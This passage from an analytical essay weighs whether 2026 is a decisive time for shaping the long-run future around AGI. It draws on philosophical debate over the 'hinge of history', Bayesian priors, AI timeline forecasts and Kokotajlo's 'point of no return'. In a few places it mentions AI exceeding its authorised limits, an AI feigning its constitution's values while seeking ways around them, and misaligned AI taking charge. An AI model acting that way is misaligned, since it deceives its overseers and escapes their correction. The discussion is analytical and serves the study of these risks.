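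He added that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could itself lock in bad ones. MacAskill has since moved somewhat closer to his view. In 2025 MacAskill wanted to stop any single country, even a democratic one, from dominating the world after AGI, and to make new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

### How exact does alignment have to be?

The first of the four steps assumes that engineers can give an AGI the goal they intend. Nobody can do this reliably yet, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

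Some philosophers doubt that better engineering will solve this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with those of humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI able to respond to reasons would treat a constitution imposed under threat of retraining as an outside constraint. The AI would pretend to hold the constitution's values while looking for ways around them. This argument assumes that AIs will come to value their own autonomy, as humans do. An AI that didn't value its autonomy might have no reason to pretend.

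Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in needs only a fairly easy kind of alignment. Human-level AGI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a system much smarter than its supervisors. A dominant institution could ban competing AIs and spend as long as it liked testing slow, expensive ones. Its founders might also accept an AGI that shared most of their values, since the alternative is to trust hundreds of generations of successors.

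How precise alignment must be also depends on how long the institution has to last. If an institution's values had a 1% chance of changing in an important way each century, they would have a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years but only a 37% chance of surviving for ten thousand. Alignment could therefore be good enough to preserve a constitution for several centuries even if it were far too crude to preserve one for a million years.

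Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment failed altogether, misaligned AI systems would end up in charge, with no return to ordinary politics. That might also settle the future for a very long time, but it would not preserve the arrangements people had made around AGI's arrival, except perhaps the decision to build it.

### Rivals

Outsiders have often ended arrangements that looked secure from the inside. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before the Allies defeated it. Japan had almost given up guns, but it rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853.

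MacAskill thinks that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so improve ever faster, would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead. So far, the lead has changed often, and open-weight models are about four months behind the best models. But this is weak evidence about a much faster contest, because the same four-month lag would mean a larger gap in capability. If capability doubled every four months, the leader would be twice as capable as a follower four months behind. If it doubled every fortnight, the leader would be about 400 times as capable.

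If no single party wins, rivals might lock in an arrangement together. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that neutral "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two states. Each side would have to confirm that all the other's military and police AIs would uphold the treaty. That would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work internally, and more trust than the United States and China have shown so far.

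MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss commitments that a country makes alone and can't revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if doing so would bring great harm to itself. Such a commitment could deter an attacker, but it could also start a war by mistake, because a country that had bound its AI to retaliate might be unable to stop it after a false alarm.

### Rulers who change their minds

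A dictator with the power to lock in the future might decide not to use it. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could give up power or reconsider its purpose. Finnveden and colleagues go further and accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change themselves.

Rulers can keep that freedom for themselves while denying it to everyone else. If they lived very long lives, they would have selfish reasons to stay in power, and they could also fear what would replace them. Liberal and fascist governments, for example, might each entrench themselves to keep the other out.

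MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs, with mixed success. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered her subjects to attend Catholic Mass, but within months of her death in 1558 her half-sister and successor, Elizabeth, had begun to outlaw the Mass. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Mary's policy depended on her successor agreeing with it, but Innocent's successors had little left to enforce because the Cathars were gone. Destroying the alternatives to a belief may therefore entrench it more reliably than trying to preserve a rule, and doing so doesn't require AGI.

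Finnveden and colleagues also argue that society will probably settle into a permanent state eventually, even if most rulers choose not to lock one in. If the chance of entering such a state were 0.1% each year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years would be 63%. This supports lock-in at some point, but it gives no particular reason to expect that the rules and rulers in place when AGI arrives would be the ones that last. If the world took 700 years to settle, those arrangements could have been replaced many times by then.

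## How much influence over the long run could fall before the end of 2026?

Even if some generation permanently settles the future, it may not be the present one. Philosophers who argue about this usually consider whole centuries, so their arguments are far from showing how much influence falls in a single year.

### Parfit's remark and MacAskill's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if humanity acted wisely in the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. He had said much the same in 1984 but never defended the claim in print. One reason he gave, in a 2015 talk, was that a single disaster, such as an asteroid strike, could end history while everyone lives on one planet.

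In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) made the remark precise enough to test and concluded that it is probably false. He measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then, instead of investing it for later. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of finding out, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. The measure depends on what people know, so it includes the fourth condition for a critical period, that people can tell which choice is better.

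MacAskill then asks whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, someone picked at random has a one in 100 million chance of being in that group. He thinks this should be the starting estimate, or prior, just as someone in Scotland who knows nothing about their sense of humour should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there.

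Raising the claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and 100 counts as decisive. The arguments that AI or engineered viruses make this time special are informal, and MacAskill doubts that they deserve millions of times as much weight as a good trial.

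MacAskill also finds the claim suspicious. If a dealer turns up a whole pack of cards in perfect order, it probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should first suspect their own reasoning, because people notice what is happening around them far more easily than what may happen in a thousand years. He gives the example of the Chinese statesman Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China at once because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Emperors still ruled China, with interruptions, for another two thousand years, so Li Si may have been partly right.

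### Do early people start with better odds?

MacAskill first published the argument in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the argument depends mostly on its low prior, and that this prior is the wrong one. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, so if it happens early it can't happen later. Ord argued that early centuries should therefore get a higher prior than late ones.

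Ord illustrated this with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If an event has not happened in $n$ periods, and nobody knows anything else about it, its chance of happening in the next period is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so if we count lives instead of years, the chance is about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant that Ord prefers. Fairly ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10%.

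MacAskill answered that, by this rule, the first human would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. The result also depends on whether counting starts at the origin of our species, the first cities or the industrial revolution. Ord pointed out that MacAskill's prior practically rules out extinction or permanent lock-in during the next hundred years, whatever the evidence. But he also admitted that Laplace's rule, counting by centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. He fell back on the weaker claim that the prior should decline over time, but nobody has settled how fast, so priors alone can't resolve the disagreement.

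Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found another weakness. MacAskill assumes that humanity has a vast future, while Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least

$$0.1 \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{7{,}700{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

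MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people is about thirteen orders of magnitude smaller. Mogensen's correction strengthens the argument for worrying about extinction, but it adds little support for the view that the laws of 2026 will bind many generations of descendants, because nearly all of the increase comes from scenarios with no descendants.

### Why two years need more evidence than a century

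Bayes's rule shows how much evidence each prior demands:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{odds before it}$$

Ord's 5% for this century is odds of 1 to 19. Raising it to 10%, or 1 to 9, requires a Bayes factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. If the 5% is spread evenly across the century's two-year periods, then 2025 and 2026 together start with 0.1%, or 1 to 999. Raising that to 10% requires a Bayes factor of 111.

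| Starting chance for this century | Bayes factor for the century to reach 10% | Bayes factor for 2025–26 to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill's 2019 post) | 11,000 | 560,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 220 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting lives) | 2.1 | 111 |

The claim that two particular years are decisive needs at least fifty times as much evidence as the same claim about their century, because a century contains fifty such periods. The evidence also has to favour those years over nearby ones. Rapid progress in AI during 2026 raises the odds for 2025–26 and 2027–28 alike, because it is about as likely whichever pair is decisive. Someone already certain that the decisive two years fall between 2025 and 2044 would start by giving 2025–26 a 10% chance, and would need a Bayes factor of 9 to raise that to 50%. Only evidence specific to those years could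 supply that factor, such as a contract or a law that settled something then.

Most people who call for early action don't need to claim that 2026 is the most influential time ever. A time could matter enormously without being the most influential, and the low prior applies only to times at or near the top. MacAskill replies that if some later time will matter even more, altruists should save their money for it. That is sound advice for a foundation but less useful to a health ministry, which can't save this year's negotiating position for later.

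### Is the present growth unusual enough?

MacAskill regards fast growth as the best reason to think the present is special. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce $10^{19}$ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can therefore last for only a short part of history, and inventions that could determine the long-run future are more likely to arrive while people are inventing quickly. But this period could include any of the next several centuries, so fast growth gives no reason to think the present century is more important than those.

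He has since become less sceptical. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from underlying mechanisms had predicted the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI better than people who, like him, expected broad trends to continue. His tally was informal, and he acknowledged that superforecasters (people who excel in forecasting contests) do not share many of his new views. He argues that the next five to ten years matter because AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once.

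Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give figures that support this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let the same computing achieve about three times as much. These multiply to 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. If investment stopped growing, the rate would fall to 4.5-fold. They think AGI may be possible within a decade, but that the current approach could equally reach its limits by the end of this decade.

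Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. If the four largest builders' planned $725 billion for 2026 grew at that rate, it would exceed the world's current annual output within six years. This is a fairly good reason to think the build-out makes this decade unusual, but it applies about as strongly to 2028 as to 2026, since the growth could continue through both years.

### Will later people choose better?

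MacAskill's other argument against the hinge claim is that knowledge keeps growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most of the dangers that could end civilisation. If that person had wanted to help the distant future, people today would probably rather have inherited the money than live with the results of how it was spent. People in 2200 may likewise wish that altruists in 2026 had saved their money for them.

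A commenter on the 2019 post objected that the first people to work on a problem can achieve far more than those who arrive when the field is crowded. Founding the study of AI safety did more good per person than making it 1% larger would do now. Mogensen thinks MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing is too unclear to support his argument. Persuading people to become altruists counts as investing, for example, but changing a society's values through religion seems to count as spending. The same problem arises with AI, because a government that hires model testers in 2026 is acting now but also buying knowledge it will use in 2030.

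Over two years, the argument from knowledge is probably stronger for AI than for most subjects. Before July 2026, legislators had no example like the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of 2028, they will have two more years of incidents, court cases and failed rules to learn from. That is a good reason to prefer 2028 if the choice is still open then.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now works at the AI Futures Project, a research group, has a name for the moment when it stops being open. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risks of AI lose most of their ability to do so. It may come years before any AI controls anything, and he gives three examples:

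- A laboratory has a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align. Rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger.
- Much weaker systems earn so much money that politicians can no longer slow their development or keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI that is good at little except persuasion has divided the public so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously.

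Only the first of these requires anything like AGI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* adds that the point of no return could easily come before world economic growth speeds up, so a government that waits for a boom before acting could act too late. Kokotajlo calls his arguments for this inconclusive.

His second example seems closest to 2026, given how many lenders and local budgets now depend on data centres. Yet that year Texas paused grid approvals, OpenAI shelved a model, and California sued OpenAI, which suggests that money had not yet made restraint impossible. Someone looking back from 2035 could still place the point of no return in 2026, because the loss of influence may be gradual and hard to notice.

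### When do forecasters expect advanced AI?

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It also forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the date by which Kokotajlo sees an even chance of this from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's date moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had underestimated how quickly AI was improving at long programming tasks.

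In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had become slightly earlier. Its preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

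Counting from August 2026, this gives about May 2028. The date would be early 2030 if either the gain doubled every ten months instead or AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure.

Two other methods, based on companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. The same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement less reassuring. They also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

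All the August forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, so the real dates could be later even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

Other groups forecast different events. On 26 July 2026, the forecast on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, meaning one system that can pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The forecast was October 2032 for a stronger version that must also assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), used a much stricter standard, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

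| Forecast | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
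| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the institute's experts gave an 80% chance. Without this assumption, the median would be later than 2050. But the institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The gap between 2028 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions. A company could replace its programmers long before AI outperformed the best lawyers and architects, and the point of no return could come before or after either event.

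### How much of a 2026 choice would survive?

Suppose 80% of a choice's remaining effect survives each year until the decisive date. After $t$ years, the share left is $0.8^t$. A choice made at the end of 2026 keeps 64% of its effect if the decisive date is the end of 2028, 13% if it is the end of 2035 and 0.5% if it is the end of 2050.

The 80% is an assumption that seems reasonable for AI rules, while 98% would suit the location of data centres.

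| Effect that survives each year | Decisive date 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.2% | practically none |
| 80% | 64% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 63% | 29% |
| 98% | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| 80% in the first year, with the yearly loss then halving | 72% | 65% | 65% |

The last row describes a self-reinforcing choice, which loses 20% of its effect in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on. After three or four years it loses almost nothing more, so it hardly matters whether the decisive date is 2035 or 2050. Estimates of how long a choice lasts can therefore matter more than forecasts of AGI. A choice that keeps 98% of its effect each year has about as much left after 24 years as one that keeps 80% has after two.

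If effects fade at a steady rate, choosing later is better, as long as the choice comes before the decisive date. If that date is the end of 2035, a rule written at the end of 2028 keeps 21% of its effect until then, while the same rule written at the end of 2026 keeps 13%. Waiting is risky because the decisive date might come before the rule is written.

Suppose the decisive date will be either just before the end of 2028 or at the end of 2035. Someone who acts at the end of 2026 keeps 64% if the date is 2028 and 13% if it is 2035. Someone who waits until the end of 2028 keeps nothing if the date is 2028 and 21% if it is 2035. If $p$ is the chance of the earlier date, acting in 2026 is better when

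$$0.64p + 0.13(1-p) > 0.21(1-p)$$

This is true when $p$ is above about 11%. If two more years of learning would let people do twice as much good with the same influence, the threshold rises to about 31%. A government can also often write a rule in 2026 and correct it in 2028, as long as the early rule doesn't get in the way of the correction.

### What someone has to believe to pick 2026

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder is mid-2028. Someone who shares that estimate and thinks the point of no return will come at about the same time is well above both thresholds and has good reason to prefer acting in 2026 to acting in 2028. They should also expect that anyone who waits until 2035 will probably be too late.

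Someone who puts the decisive date in 2050 and expects effects to fade by 20% a year should reach the opposite conclusion, because a choice made at the end of 2035 would keep 3.5% of its effect by then, about seven times as much as one made at the end of 2026. The year hardly matters for something as durable as a data-centre site. If effects fade by only 2% a year, a choice made in 2026 would keep 62% of its effect in 2050, and one made in 2028 would keep 64%.

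Self-reinforcement doesn't make 2026 special either. If a choice's influence grew by 10% a year, a choice made at the end of 2026 would have 21% more influence at any later date than the same choice made at the end of 2028. But one made at the end of 2024 would have 21% more than that. Increasing returns are therefore a stronger reason to think earlier years were critical than to think 2026 was.

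2026 was a better time to choose than 2024 or 2028 only if people had learned something by then that they needed to choose well, and the choice becomes much harder or less useful soon afterwards. A decisive date around 2028 could cause that, but a particular choice can also have its own deadline. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was such a deadline for its private investors, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.
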